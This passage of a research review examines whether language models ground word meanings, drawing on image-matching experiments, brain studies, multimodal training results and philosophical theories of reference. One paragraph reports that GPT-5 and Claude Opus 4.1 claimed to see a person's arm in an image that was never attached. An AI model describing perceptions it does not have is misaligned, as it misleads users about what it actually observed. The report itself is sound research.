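Here Xᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture categories i and j, Y_π(i)π(j) is the similarity between the words assigned to them, and l measures the mismatch between the two similarities. If pictures of cats are more similar to pictures of dogs than to pictures of aeroplanes, the correctly matched words should show the same pattern.

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments, and adding more soon makes the number too large to check. Leading commercial software failed on problems with fewer than 30 categories, so Schnaus and colleagues designed a better search method. They found that many sets of categories could be matched well above chance. They also built a simple image classifier that had some success without using any labelled pictures.

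Success depended heavily on which categories were used, and the researchers developed a way to choose sets likely to work. Koepke and colleagues point out that the experiments used fairly small, tidy collections and that such results do not scale to ordinary images and text. The main method also used pictures already sorted into categories, and sorting them is a large part of learning a concept. Naming categories is also easier than answering Bender and Koller's question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

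Schnaus and colleagues' results still weaken the reasoning behind Bender and Koller's prediction, because similarity of structure alone was sometimes enough to match words to pictures. But before attempting any matching, the researchers found that scrambling the correct pairs made the two sets of similarities fit worse, even for networks with random, untrained weights. Some of the fit must therefore come from the pictures and descriptions themselves rather than from anything the networks learned.

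Matching works much better between two language models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without knowing which vectors stand for the same text. In one case, 99 percent of the translated vectors were closer to the correct text's vector than to any other among 8,192 candidates. This supports the idea that text models share a common structure, but because both models learned from text, the result doesn't show that this structure corresponds to anything outside text.

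### Captions and the visual cortex

Language models can be compared with the human brain, which undoubtedly sees. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. Other people had written captions for the photographs, and the researchers gave these captions, but not the photographs, to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector.

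The caption vectors predicted activity across the higher visual areas of the brain, in some of them almost as well as other people's brain activity did. The method also predicted more activity in the regions known to respond to people, places or food when it was given invented sentences about each. The researchers also worked in the other direction. They predicted a caption vector from a person's brain activity and looked up the closest of 3.1 million captions, which often described well what the person had seen.

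Doerig and colleagues then tested how much of this came from single words. Vectors for whole captions predicted brain activity better than lists of the objects in the picture or averages of the vectors for separate words. But scrambling the word order hardly changed the caption vectors, so grammar contributed little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* goes further and attributes much of the match to shallow word content. Across the language models it tested, agreement with the brain at the first layer had a correlation of 0.97 with the agreement that later layers reached.

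The people who wrote the captions had looked at the pictures and picked out what mattered, which is much of what higher visual areas do. The match therefore depends partly on what the writers saw and chose to describe. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, people's judgements of how similar pictures were and how similar sentences were predicted activity in much the same visual areas, about equally well. This suggests that these areas represent scenes in a form that language can largely convey. A text-only model can learn that form from descriptions, but it has no counterpart to the earlier stages of vision.

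### From shared structure to reference

If the matching worked perfectly, it would pair the word "coconut" with pictures of coconuts. Bender and Koller's octopus could then find the coconut on the beach if someone gave it a camera and a good search method. Text would therefore contain enough information to connect words to things, which is more than Bender and Koller allowed in their original argument. But this would not show that the octopus's word was about coconuts before the matching.

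Two philosophical critiques of the Platonic hypothesis concern this gap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share structure, but denies that they are converging on reality, arguing that reality is not a representation and so representations cannot converge to it. It also notes that words and pictures have the same structure in Huh and colleagues' proof because the proof assumes that both record every event exactly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a match may be a spurious correlation unless something further determines what a representation is about, and it suggests studying how a system uses the representation in a task. Williams similarly requires that a match explain why the system succeeds.

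Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows why even a perfect match between text-trained and image-trained models would not be enough to establish what a word refers to. Twin Earth's rivers look like ours but contain a different liquid, XYZ. A method that compares only structure would match our word "water" to photographs of those rivers as readily as to photographs of our own.

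## Training experiments that add or withhold images

A model with vision may handle the concept of a shadow better than a model without it for reasons other than images, because two finished models rarely differ in only one way. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, for instance, images were one difference among many. In a training experiment, researchers keep the network's design and the amount of data fixed and change one factor, such as whether pictures accompany the words. If the results then differ by more than chance, that factor is the cause. The method is therefore well suited to finding out how a system acquired its abilities. However, researchers have to train every version themselves, which is expensive, so most of the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

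### What text-only models can draw

A language model that has never received an image can still draw by writing a program. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 without image input to write programs that draw shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes. They scored each drawing by how high a separate vision-language model ranked the correct caption among the possible captions.

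The models drew a cake shaped like a car and arranged a row of bicycles correctly, but they did worse as the subjects became more complex. They also got textures and exact shapes wrong and had trouble with digits. When the researchers repeatedly told a model that its code did not represent the subject accurately and asked it to do better, its drawings became better than the best of 20 separate attempts. Nobody showed the model its drawings, so it must have had some visual knowledge that its first attempt did not reflect.

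The same models were bad at recognising drawings. People drew objects and scenes in a program that recorded each drawing as code, and the models had to pick the right description from five. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored 23 percent on objects and 21 percent on scenes, and the best result was GPT-3.5's 38 percent on scenes. Unlike people, the models often failed to recognise things that they could draw. Part of their drawing skill may have come from programs on the internet whose comments name what the code draws, and the researchers' recordings had no such comments.

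Sharma and colleagues also used the drawings to train a vision network. They blended about 80,000 of them into 1.3 million training images, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort real photographs using the network's representations. The classifier was right 36 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for an untrained network, 24 percent for one trained on fractals and 56 percent for one trained on photographs. The drawings therefore share some structure with real scenes. But training on images from a collection of graphics programs written by people gave 45 percent, and adding the models' drawings raised that only to 46.

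Drawing by code has improved much since then. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra 200 prompts and had another model check the drawings for the right objects, numbers, positions and so on. The drawings passed 83.0 percent of the checks when GPT-6-Astra never saw its canvas and 85.6 percent when it did. They were much less realistic than a dedicated image generator's, especially in drawings of people. GPT-6-Astra also takes images as input, so its success does not show how much a model can learn about appearance from text.

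### How text prepares a model for images

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied the text that models learned from and gave them all the same image training afterwards. Any difference in how well the models answered questions about pictures had to come from the text. The researchers ran over 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on text from 16 sources, including code, law, food and literature.

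They then connected each model to a *vision encoder*, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. They used a million captioned images to train a small network to convert those vectors into a form the language model could use. Next, they trained each combined model on 3.5 million example requests, about 2 million of them with images. Finally, they evaluated the models on 16 public tests in four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need outside knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging depth.

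Scores usually rose with model size and the amount of training text, but scores on reading text and charts depended much more on model size. The kind of training text mattered too. In one comparison, the researchers trained sixteen 3-billion-parameter models, each on a single source. The models that did best on the vision-centric tasks had learned either from text full of reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or from text that describes visible things, such as writing about art and food.

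When Han and colleagues mixed the sources, scores kept rising until reasoning made up about 75 percent of the text. Visual descriptions were necessary, but their benefit levelled off after a small amount. The best blend was about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. These exact proportions are less reliable than the general trend, because average scores in this search ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 percent and the researchers used the same random seed throughout, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary by chance.

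Han and colleagues conclude that training on text prepares a model for vision in two separable ways. It builds skill at reasoning, which grows with code and mathematics, and a readiness to perceive what is in a picture, which seems to come from varied text in general. Across 105 models, scores on general questions correlated with scores on reading text and charts, and scores on knowledge questions correlated with scores on vision-centric tasks. The correlations were only 0.37 and 0.33, so they are weak support for the split.

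The researchers got better evidence by changing the other parts of the system. They tried three vision encoders, and with each one, more reasoning text improved scores on reasoning tasks. Perception scores followed no common pattern across the encoders. They also removed some of the example requests from the image training. Models trained without the perception-focused requests got much worse at general questions and at reading text and charts. Removing the reasoning-focused ones did less damage, presumably because the models had already learned to reason from text.

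The training text still made some difference to perception. On 1,861 questions about whether something was present in a picture, the model trained on ordinary web pages did best, and its lead was clearest for small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that web pages mention many minor details that other sources leave out.

These small models still reasoned poorly. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, another language model judged 4.5 percent of the explanations logically sound for models pretrained without code reasoning, and 9.5 percent for models pretrained only on code reasoning. The explanations also became more than six times as long, so part of what transferred from code may have been a tendency to write things out.

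**Answering without the picture.** A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the wording alone. For example, "yellow" is a good guess when the question is what colour the banana is. Han and colleagues used this in what they call *blind visual instruction tuning*, where the model trains on questions and answers first without the images and then with them. They tried it on two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. One model's training text was mixed to suit language tasks, and the other's had more code and mathematics. The table shows their scores in percent.

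| Pretraining text | Blind stage | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language mix | No | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| Language mix | Yes | 48.2 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| More code and mathematics | No | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| More code and mathematics | Yes | 50.9 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 47.3 | 39.6 |

The blind training stage, which withholds images, raised average scores by about 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 points from the better mix of text. It helped most on knowledge questions, where a model can often work out a likely answer without the image, and lowered scores on reading text and charts, where the answer is usually only in the image. The stage also teaches the answer format, which may explain some of the gain.

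Some commercial models also guess when the image is missing. Han and colleagues asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, without attaching one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both answered that they saw a person's arm, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the missing image. The researchers tried only two such questions, so they could not measure how common this guessing is. Still, a better score on image questions can come from better guessing as well as from better use of the picture, which is also true of the gains from code and mathematics.

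### Whether images help a model learn words

Children hear far less language than a large model reads, and usually hear it while looking at things. Images might therefore matter most when text is scarce. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, tested this with small networks and datasets of 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned images. One version of the network received only captions, such as "a dog chasing a ball", and another received each caption with its picture. A third received the picture with "dog", "chasing" and "ball" as separate labels, so it could not learn from which words appear together.

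With little data, the networks that learned from pictures and single words were better than the caption-only networks at judging how related two words are and at predicting the features of things, such as that apples are edible. They were worse at telling whether two words were synonyms or opposites, and at telling nouns from verbs. Their advantage was in concrete words, and they did badly on verbs, perhaps because a still photograph shows little about actions. With the most data, the caption-only networks matched or beat them even on the tasks where pictures had helped.

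Training on pictures with full captions rarely combined the benefits of both. GIT predicts each word of a caption from the picture and the words before it. At the largest data size, it rated how related words are in almost the same way as the network trained without pictures. It had learned to use images when writing captions, but its word meanings came almost entirely from the text. CLIP, which learns to match whole captions to pictures, learned word meanings less well from full captions than from single words. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current methods are bad at combining the two sources. The images did contain useful information, since the single-word networks had learned something from them that the text did not supply.

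Older kinds of word vector may be easier to improve. *Language with Vision* (2022) trained such vectors on two small text collections and then adjusted them using images, which brought the similarities between them closer to people's judgements.

**The BabyLM challenge.** Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person might hear while growing up. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a new track for models that also learn from images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models that year. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track drew one entry the following year, which averaged 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.3 and 49.7 for the two baselines. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*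 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers dropped the separate track for 2026 because it drew few entries and none beat the baselines, though entrants may still use images.

This record is weaker evidence against the usefulness of images than it looks. The organisers' dataset for the image track replaced half of the ordinary text with captions, so models trained on it also saw fewer conversations and stories. That could explain why multimodal models do worse on grammar. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* partly fixed this problem by averaging the parameters of multimodal and text-only models. Ganescu and colleagues did beat the baselines at the 2025 workshop, and they argued that the ready-made image vectors the organisers supplied were limiting models' performance.

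In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video with speech, recorded by a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

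Bender and Koller's octopus faces this test on the beach, where it has to pick out the coconut. An ordinary neural network passed an easy version after very little experience and with no built-in knowledge of language, although the researchers had helped by transcribing the speech. The study did not test whether the pictures gave the network better concepts than the words alone would have.

In 2025, Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues studied how links between words and the things they name form inside a network. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the thing being present in a scene and one for somebody saying its name. The network learned to connect the two, although it was trained only to predict the next token. The link depended mainly on attention in the middle layers, which carried information from the thing to the point where its name was about to appear. In the basic version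 the scene was also made of tokens, but the researchers found the same mechanism when they used images.

Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) argue in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* that adding images or robot bodies will not be enough for deep understanding while models receive their training data in random order. Children build complicated concepts on simpler ones. The BabyLM competition offers a partial test of the argument, because many entrants have arranged their text from simple to difficult. Charpentier and colleagues report that this was again the most popular approach in 2025, but that the best results came from changes to the network or to what it was trained to predict. Sorting sentences by difficulty is very different from how a child learns, so the argument remains largely untested.

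### Accepting images without being changed by them

Zhuang and colleagues' GIT network could use pictures, but its word meanings stayed much the same as those it had learned from text. Singh and colleagues tested whether this is also true of much larger models. They call a model *weakly multimodal* if it can answer questions about images but handles text just as it would have without training on images. In a *strongly multimodal* model, learning from images also changes how the model represents text, so it should get better at text problems that are easier to solve by picturing them.

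Developers usually build a vision-language model from a finished language model. They attach a vision encoder and train the combination to answer questions about images, which also changes the language model's parameters. The researchers could therefore compare the same language model before and after this training. They compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral.

The task was to count the rectangles and trapeziums that a short program would draw. (A trapezium here has one pair of parallel sides of unequal length.) The program lists the lines in random order. One of the researchers' examples has these eight, with coordinates rounded to one decimal place:

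| Line | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (109.4, 158.6) | (118.1, 215.8) |
| 2 | (59.6, 153.5) | (109.4, 158.6) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.0) | (79.0, 1.5) |
| 4 | (79.0, 1.5) | (78.0, 53.5) |
| 5 | (118.1, 215.8) | (39.5, 207.8) |
| 6 | (39.5, 207.8) | (59.6, 153.5) |
| 7 | (78.0, 53.5) | (0.0, 52.0) |
| 8 | (0.0, 52.0) | (1.0, 0.0) |

To solve it from the text, you first find lines that share endpoints. Line 3 ends where line 4 begins, line 4 leads to line 7, line 7 to line 8, and line 8 back to the start of line 3. Lines 2, 1, 5 and 6 form the other closed shape. Both shapes have four sides, so you also need their angles. Line 3 moves 78.0 across and 1.5 down, and line 4 moves −1.0 across and 52.0 down. Two lines meet at a right angle if multiplying their movements across, multiplying their movements down and adding the results gives zero:

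78.0 × (−1.0) + 1.5 × 52.0 = 0

The other corners of this shape are also right angles, so it is a rectangle. In the second shape, the same sum for lines 2 and 1 is about 725, so that corner is not a right angle. Lines 2 and 5 are parallel but 50 and 79 units long, so the shape is a trapezium. Anyone who sees the picture can tell the two shapes apart at a glance.

The vision-language models did well when given the picture but far worse when given only the program, where they did about as badly as the language models they had started from. This was true with or without solved examples in the prompt, and with or without written reasoning before the answer. Written reasoning did help the models count all the shapes, because they could follow the lines around each closed loop, but they still could not reliably say what kind of shape each loop was.

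Image training also added almost nothing to what probes could recover from the models' internal states. Given the states for a program, one probe could estimate the number of each shape better than chance, and another could match the program to its picture as represented by the vision model DINOv2. Both probes did much better on the language models than on a network with random weights, so the models had learned something about spatial structure from text. The matching test with ordinary captions and photographs also showed almost no benefit from image training.

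A study of Google's Gemma 3 found that words and pictures have similar representations almost from the model's first layer, but this does not necessarily contradict the evidence above. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the model's internal state for a word such as "Jupiter" and gradually altered a grey image until it produced a state pointing in a similar direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. Even when they used the first of Gemma 3's 34 layers, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals if it was told to look for an animal. However, the researchers did not compare Gemma 3 with a version from before image training. The match could exist because image training fits pictures to existing word representations, as one would expect of a weakly multimodal model.

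**A different training objective.** Singh and colleagues also tried to change the text representations directly. They made two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with vision. One copy, the teacher, received the picture and did not change. The other, the student, received only the program. Training adjusted the student so that its internal state just before answering came closer to the teacher's, by minimising

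(1/Ld) Σ ‖s_ℓ − t_ℓ‖²

where s_ℓ and t_ℓ are the student's and teacher's states at layer ℓ, scaled to the same length, L is the number of layers and d is how many numbers each state contains. The student was thus learning to have the state it would have had if it had seen the picture. Nothing in this training mentioned counting or gave the number of shapes.

The student then usually counted shapes from programs better than both the original language model and the ordinary version with vision. The improvement was large when the prompt contained only the task, and modest when it included solved examples. It also held for programs with five to eight shapes, although the student had trained on no more than four. But scores on general tests dropped slightly, from 72.5 to 70.1 percent on one broad test of knowledge.

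The student had practiced on this kind of program and the other models had not, which may explain some of its improvement. Training another copy on programs paired with the wrong pictures would show how much. The study also used only one artificial task. Even so, the student did better at a text problem after learning from pictures, so images can change how a model represents text. Ordinary image training does little to encourage this change, because it rewards correct answers to questions that come with a picture, and a model can give those without changing how it represents text.

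## What human feedback adds

Developers can also train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Some philosophers think this training can connect the model's internal states to things outside the text, even if the model never receives an image.

### How selection could give a state its meaning

Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow their account of reference from theories that philosophers developed for animals. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state for that reason. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke for carrying that information. By contrast, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges helped animals see. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the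 scene.

Suppose that a language model has an internal state that becomes active when a text concerns poisonous mushrooms. The account would apply to it as follows:

1. People ate death caps and fell ill, and other people wrote about it. What the training text contains about death caps therefore depends on the mushrooms themselves, so the state carries information about which mushrooms are poisonous.
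2. A user asks whether death caps are safe to eat. Raters prefer the answer that they are deadly, because it is true. Training strengthens whatever produced that answer inside the model, including this state.
3. The model now has the state partly because it carried correct information about mushrooms. Carrying that information has become its function, so if it stays inactive for a poisonous species, it is wrong about that species.

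The information reaches the model through other people, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not consider this a problem. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it because of what others have told them.

Pretraining meets the selection condition less clearly, because it rewards the model for predicting the next word even when the text is false. If a web page says that death caps are safe, the model is rewarded for predicting "safe". The two philosophers argue, more tentatively, that prediction may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. The Othello model had to track the discs to predict legal moves, so training on moves alone may have selected its internal states because they tracked the board.

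### Cameras and bodies

On this account, adding a camera does not automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have far more sensorimotor grounding than a language model, but its task would still be to continue a recording, much as a language model continues a text.

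They reach the same conclusion about two real systems. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in this training that selects its states for being right about the world. SayCan combines a language model with a robot. When someone asks for an apple, the language model writes steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and other software moves the robot. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the apple arrives, so the robot's body makes no difference to what the model's states refer to. A simulated agent from 2020 is a better candidate. It explored a virtual room, learned that a certain object was called a "dax", and earned a reward for picking up the right object when told to.

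The verdict on CLIP is hard to defend. Training penalises CLIP for matching a photograph of a dog with the caption "a cat", and the correct caption usually depends on what was in front of the camera. This training signal seems at least as closely tied to the world as a rater's preference between two paragraphs. The claim about SayCan is more convincing. In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training, unlike SayCan's, combines perception, action and success.

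### Do raters reward the truth?

Developers often tell raters to prefer honest answers, but raters can reward only what seems true to them. If most raters wrongly believe that any mushroom a slug has nibbled is safe for people, they will prefer answers that repeat this belief, and training will strengthen the model's internal states that track what slugs eat. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a representation does not have to be accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed attack, but their internal states still represent predators.

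But real predators ate the animals that failed to detect them, so selection depended on the facts. A rater who prefers a bad answer about mushrooms doesn't fall ill as a result. Training on human feedback selects directly for what the rater believes, and for truth only as far as that belief depends on the facts. The account therefore works best for questions that raters know about or look up, and worst where they judge by tone, length or a popular myth. When another model does the rating, as is now common, the connection to the facts is even less direct. Training on checkable rewards avoids this problem, since code passes or fails its tests whatever anyone believes, but it mostly covers mathematics and programming.

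Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection. Theories that explain reference through selection gained credibility from the case of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and on Cojocariu's view their link to the world is borrowed from the human raters. That alone does not seem to rule out reference. A handler who rewards a truffle dog with treats also selects which of its responses persist, and few people would deny that the trained dog's states are about truffles. But the dog also smells the truffles, so the example does not answer Harnad's demand for direct contact.

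A reader commenting on the 2026 post asks why a simple controller would not qualify as well. An oven's temperature controller has internal states that track how far the temperature is from its target and for how long. Engineers tuned those states because they guide the heating successfully. If selection for useful information is enough for reference, the controller seems to represent temperature. The best reply is probably to accept this. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that the neurons that represent edges do not understand edges. But reference then becomes a very modest achievement, because a model could refer to poison and still lack most of the concept, such as the knowledge that a poison can be harmless in a tiny dose.

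### Meaning from public language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that feedback training should decide whether a model's states have meaning, because it is a small step compared with pretraining and is not why models are impressive. Before anyone tuned it, GPT-3 outperformed earlier models on many language tasks, even though some of those models had extra training for the tasks.

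This is not a strong objection to a theory in which what an internal state is about depends on its history. A perfectly forged banknote buys as much as a real one until somebody notices, but its origin means it still isn't money. Strangely, though, the theory implies that if a base model and its tuned version both wrote "Death caps are deadly", only the tuned version's internal states would be about death caps.

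Grindrod's other argument concerns pretraining. A model could become very good at predicting a large body of text in an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing, so success at prediction does not by itself connect a model to the world. Grindrod concludes that philosophers should stop looking for meaning in the model's states and look at the language it uses, as Mandelkern and Linzen did with the name "Peano".

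Grindrod draws on two philosophers of language, Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan. Evans distinguished the producers of a name from its consumers. People who knew Aristotle were producers, because they could recognise him and add new information about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, who picked up the name along with stories about the man but still refers to Aristotle by using it. Language models would be consumers of every name they use. Millikan held that a word means what it does because of the purpose that has kept it in circulation. On this view, a use of a word is meaningful if that purpose helps to explain why the word was produced. The purpose doesn't explain why an ant happens to trace a word in the sand, and it explains little about the output of a program that only tracks which word usually follows which. Grindrod thinks it does help to explain a large model's output, because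 the model has learned the many factors that lead people to use the word.

If this is right, base models already use words meaningfully, and feedback adds nothing to their reference. But several people can share a name, and philosophers often say the speaker's intention settles which one they mean. Grindrod suggests later conversation might settle it instead. This only partly answers the objection that reference needs an intention, since a model's words would have no definite referent if nobody replied.

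Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference from human language but considers reference alone too thin. We judge whether someone is referring to Paris by what they can do with the name, such as tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept a correction, explain how the city relates to other things, and return to the topic later. Rhee calls these abilities together a *referential profile*, and argues that a model has a limited version of it, derived from language and stored numerically.

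A profile of this kind is close to what this report means by a concept, and researchers can measure parts of it. A model's profile might differ from ours even if its states do refer. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models' states have "alien" contents, which divide up the world in ways that suit the models' training and match no human concept.

### Similarity judgements from 77 models

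Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of tuned and untuned models, reported in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They tested 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 everyday objects. Each model answered about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" From each model's answers, they built a 30-dimensional map in which objects the model judged similar lie close together. For people, they used an existing map that other researchers had built from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 participants.

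To compare two maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map until it fitted the human one as closely as possible, and then calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between the maps) / (squared spread of the human map)

A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and a score of 0.3 means the model's map accounts for 30 percent of the variation in the human map.

Tuned models scored clearly higher than base models. Larger models and models with more training text also did better, but size, data and tuning tend to be correlated, so the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13. The width of the network's layers and the length of text it can handle had coefficients of 0.04 to 0.05. The number of parameters and the amount of training text had no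 further predictive value. Tuning was again a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

Image training made no difference when the researchers considered it alone. With the other factors held constant, it predicted a lower score (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.05). That is not a small effect, but the estimate is very uncertain, and few of the models had trained on images. The result is better evidence that images do not help much than that they do harm.

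"Instruction tuning" is also a loose label here. Many models released under that description have had preference training too, so the coefficient of 0.13 cannot be credited to example answers or to feedback alone. For four models, Studdiford and colleagues could test a checkpoint after each stage:

| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
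| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

Preference training is the only stage that raised every model's score, though by only 0.01 in the two OLMo models. Instruction tuning lowered Llama's score, and preference training only returned it to its starting level. Training with checkable rewards raised Llama's score but reversed most of the smaller OLMo model's gains. Because the results vary so much across just four models, the averages are a poor guide to what any stage does in general.

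An earlier checkpoint from Instella's pretraining scored 0.106. The rest of pretraining added 0.135, and all later tuning added 0.133. So even in a model that benefited a lot from tuning, pretraining produced at least as much of the human-like structure as tuning did.

### Better concepts or better answers?

Studdiford and colleagues built their maps from the models' answers, not their internal states. Base models continue text, and they were given only the question followed by the word "Answer:". A base model that sometimes ignored the question would have a blurred map even if its concepts were as good as a tuned model's. Some of the tuned models' advantage may therefore come from following instructions.

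Two other scores in the study support this suspicion. The researchers also tested fastText, which supplies static word vectors like those in Barenholtz's comparison. It is tiny compared with the language models and learns from text without human feedback, but its map was notably close to the human one. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any of the 77 models, but it scored lower than some of them.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, also looked inside the models. They used 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, each answered by at least 17 people. For every layer of a model, they checked which of the two words had an internal state more similar to the third word's, and counted how often this matched the majority's answer. Guessing would match the majority half the time, and the average person matched it 82 percent of the time. The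 table covers 14 of the 32 models they tested, seven base models and their tuned versions, using each model's best layer.

| Model | Base, internal states | Tuned, internal states | Tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| OpenELM 450M | 82% | 81% | none valid |
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
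| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |

In the Llama and OpenELM families, tuning barely changed the internal states, because the base models already agreed with the majority about as often as a typical person does. Tuning changed them substantially in Minitron and Qwen. But models do not always need tuning to reach the human level of agreement, since a base model with only 450 million parameters reached it from prediction alone.

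In small models, the answers were much less reliable than the internal states. The smallest Qwen model had human-like internal states after tuning but answered no better than chance. Only the larger models answered as well as their states would allow. Inferring a model's concepts from its answers, as Studdiford and colleagues had to do, is therefore risky, especially when the model is small.

A model can match the majority's choices well and still measure similarity differently. Most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer in meaning to "cat", but "rat" was closer in every base model's internal states. Both choices are reasonable, since rats and cats are both small mammals and cats meow.

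### The loss of variety

Both of these studies compare models with people's pooled answers, but a model could move closer to the average while losing the variety around it. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested for this loss of variety by having each model play many different people. The researchers gave the model invented backgrounds, such as an age, a home town and a job, or made its choice of words more random.

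One task was to name the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Every participant, real or simulated, answered twice. If people all share one vague idea of the colour of obligation, a person's two answers should differ about as much as two people's answers do. If each person has a definite idea of their own, the person's two answers should be much closer together. The researchers measured this for each word as

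d = average of |own − others| / √2

where "own" is the distance between one person's two colours and "others" is the typical distance between different people's colours. For example, if a person's two choices are 10 units apart and different people's choices are 40 apart, that person contributes 30/√2, or about 21. If both distances are 30, the contribution is zero.

People averaged 15.8 across the words, and every model scored much lower. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower on average than the other models. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose a wide range of colours, while the models gave only a handful, often ones that match a common phrase, such as green for jealousy.

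The other task used similarity questions about animals and American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated from the pattern of answers how likely a group was to hold more than one version of each concept. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored well below this and, unlike people, did not vary more about politicians than about animals. Preference training lowered the probability by a further 0.08.

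The simulated people disagreed with one another about as often as real people do, or more. But their disagreements looked more like noise than like a split between groups with different views, such as one where some people think of a politician mainly as a conservative and others as a New Yorker.

The study is weaker evidence about human feedback than its results suggest. It compared five pairs of models, and in four of them the preferences came from another AI system. The fifth pair was a base Llama 2 model and its chat version, which was trained on human preferences, but the researchers had to leave out the base model because too many of its answers were invalid. Most of the remaining comparisons are between instruction-tuned models and models trained on preferences from AI raters. All the models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024.

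A model that gives less varied answers may still have the concepts, just as holding one view of a politician doesn't make a person worse at understanding politics. The loss of variety matters more if researchers want to use models in place of survey participants, which was the main concern of Murthy and colleagues, or if a model assumes that every user means the same thing by a word. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that people bring their differing concepts of love or democracy closer together in conversation, by noticing misunderstandings and asking what the other person means. A ranking of two finished answers gives a model much less opportunity to do this, because it shows which answer a rater preferred but not that the rater and the user had different things in mind.

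### Creating, selecting or expressing concepts

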